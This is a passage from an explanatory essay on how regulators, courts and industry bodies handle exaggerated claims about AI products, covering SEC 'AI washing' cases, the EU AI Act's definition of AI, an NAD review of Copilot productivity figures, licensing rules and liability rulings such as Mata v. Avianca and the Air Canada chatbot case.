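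A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC might use the marketing materials only to compare the companies' safety promises with their conduct. But it could also find claims about professional work in them, along with internal test results that show whether the companies had grounds for those claims.

### When the customer is an investor

Companies also make claims about AI to raise money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has brought several cases over AI washing, the practice of making false or exaggerated claims about whether a company uses AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over such claims. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in AI that predicted which companies would do well, but the SEC found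 that Delphia could not do this.

Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI that took orders at drive-through windows, and told investors that the AI removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. Presto settled without paying a penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with defrauding investors, from whom the company had raised more than $40 million. Nate's app was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. Prosecutors allege that the app completed effectively none of them without human help, and that workers in a Philippine call centre made the purchases instead. Builder.ai, by contrast, had a working code generator.

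These cases are easier to prove than cases about the quality of AI's work, because investigators can count how many orders a person handled. They would have to decide what good tax advice is before they could find out whether software gives it as well as an accountant.

### What counts as AI in law

A vendor can avoid AI washing and still mislead buyers with the word "AI", because its legal definitions are broad. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The definition covers such systems whether or not they adapt after the vendor supplies them.

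Three of the accounting practice's four products would probably count as AI under the Act: the chatbot, the late-payment score and the receipt scanner. The matching tool would not, because the Act's introduction excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A vendor could therefore truthfully call the scanner "AI" in the same brochure that describes what chatbots can do.

The broad definition is less of a problem for regulators, because the Act distinguishes between uses. It puts stricter requirements on systems that sort job applicants than on most office tools, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. But a buyer can infer almost nothing about a product's ability from the fact that it meets the definition.

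The DoNotPay order doesn't mention AI in its definition of the products it covers. It applies to any online product that supposedly provides professional services, so DoNotPay couldn't escape it by replacing the chatbot with a set of fixed rules.

### Microsoft's productivity figures

The US advertising industry also regulates itself, partly through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews advertisements and recommends changes. In June 2025 NAD reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Microsoft had advertised that 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive, with the share rising the longer they had used it.

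The figures came from a survey. The NAD accepted them as evidence of what users believed but not of an actual gain in productivity, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or make its basis clear. Microsoft disagreed with some of the NAD's conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations.

The distinction matters because people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial were. Microsoft's users may well have been right, but only measuring their work could show that.

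The NAD can act faster than a court and doesn't need to prove fraud, but companies take part voluntarily. Its approval doesn't protect them from the FTC, which makes its own decisions.

### Who answers for the work

Software doesn't gain a professional licence even if its vendor can fully substantiate its claims. Licensing laws reserve some work for people who have passed exams and whom a regulator can suspend. These laws can therefore prevent a vendor from selling a service that works well, and critics reasonably object that they also protect professionals from cheaper competition. Supporters argue that clients often can't judge professional work and need someone to hold responsible when it goes wrong.

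Many jobs do not legally require a licence. In the United States, people can keep a company's books without one, so a vendor can sell software that does the same. The vendor still needs evidence to claim that the software does the work as well as a bookkeeper.

Some newer laws address AI that appears to have a licence. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from using titles or phrases that suggest an AI system's care or advice comes from a licensed health professional. The ban covers advertising and the system's output to users. Health licensing boards can enforce it. The law doesn't apply to AI lawyers or accountants.

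Courts have generally held the person or company that used the AI responsible. A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case involving invented citations, the judge wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing in their duties.

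The principle also applies outside the professions. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

Our accounting practice would likewise be responsible for an agent's bad advice, even if the vendor had enough evidence to advertise the agent as a replacement for an accountant.

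### Why the large laboratories' claims remain untested

The FTC's cases so far have mostly been against small companies with little or no evidence for their claims. The agency has continued to bring them under both recent administrations. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded from a May 2026 case that the FTC will act when the victims are businesses. But DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI all settled, so no court had to decide how much evidence a company needs before it can say that AI performs like a professional. Each order binds only the company it names and people acting with that company.

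A case against a large laboratory would be harder to prove. Laboratories run real tests, report many results that are literally true and explain some of the conditions in footnotes. OpenAI discloses, for example, that the scores it reports are the highest its model achieved at any effort setting. The FTC would probably have to show that buyers took such a score as a promise about ordinary use, and that the footnote didn't correct that impression.

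The FTC's policy could give the laboratories another defence. The agency is more cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie about them. A monthly AI subscription is cheap and frequently bought, but it is often hard to evaluate, since a client who receives tax advice may not discover for years that it left out a deadline.

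Business customers also have more ways to protect themselves than most of DoNotPay's subscribers had. They can run a trial or negotiate a guarantee, and a rival vendor can sue over false advertising. But a small accounting firm has no testing department and little bargaining power, and a rival that advertises its own scores in the same way may not want a court to examine such advertising.

The FTC could start by surveying buyers about what they believe. Its policies already allow it to use consumer surveys as evidence of what an advertisement implies. It could show accountants a launch page with a score of 75% under the heading "Professional" and ask how much of their own work they would expect the product to do without correction. If many answered "about three quarters", the vendor would need evidence that the product can do that much of their work, as well as evidence for the score.
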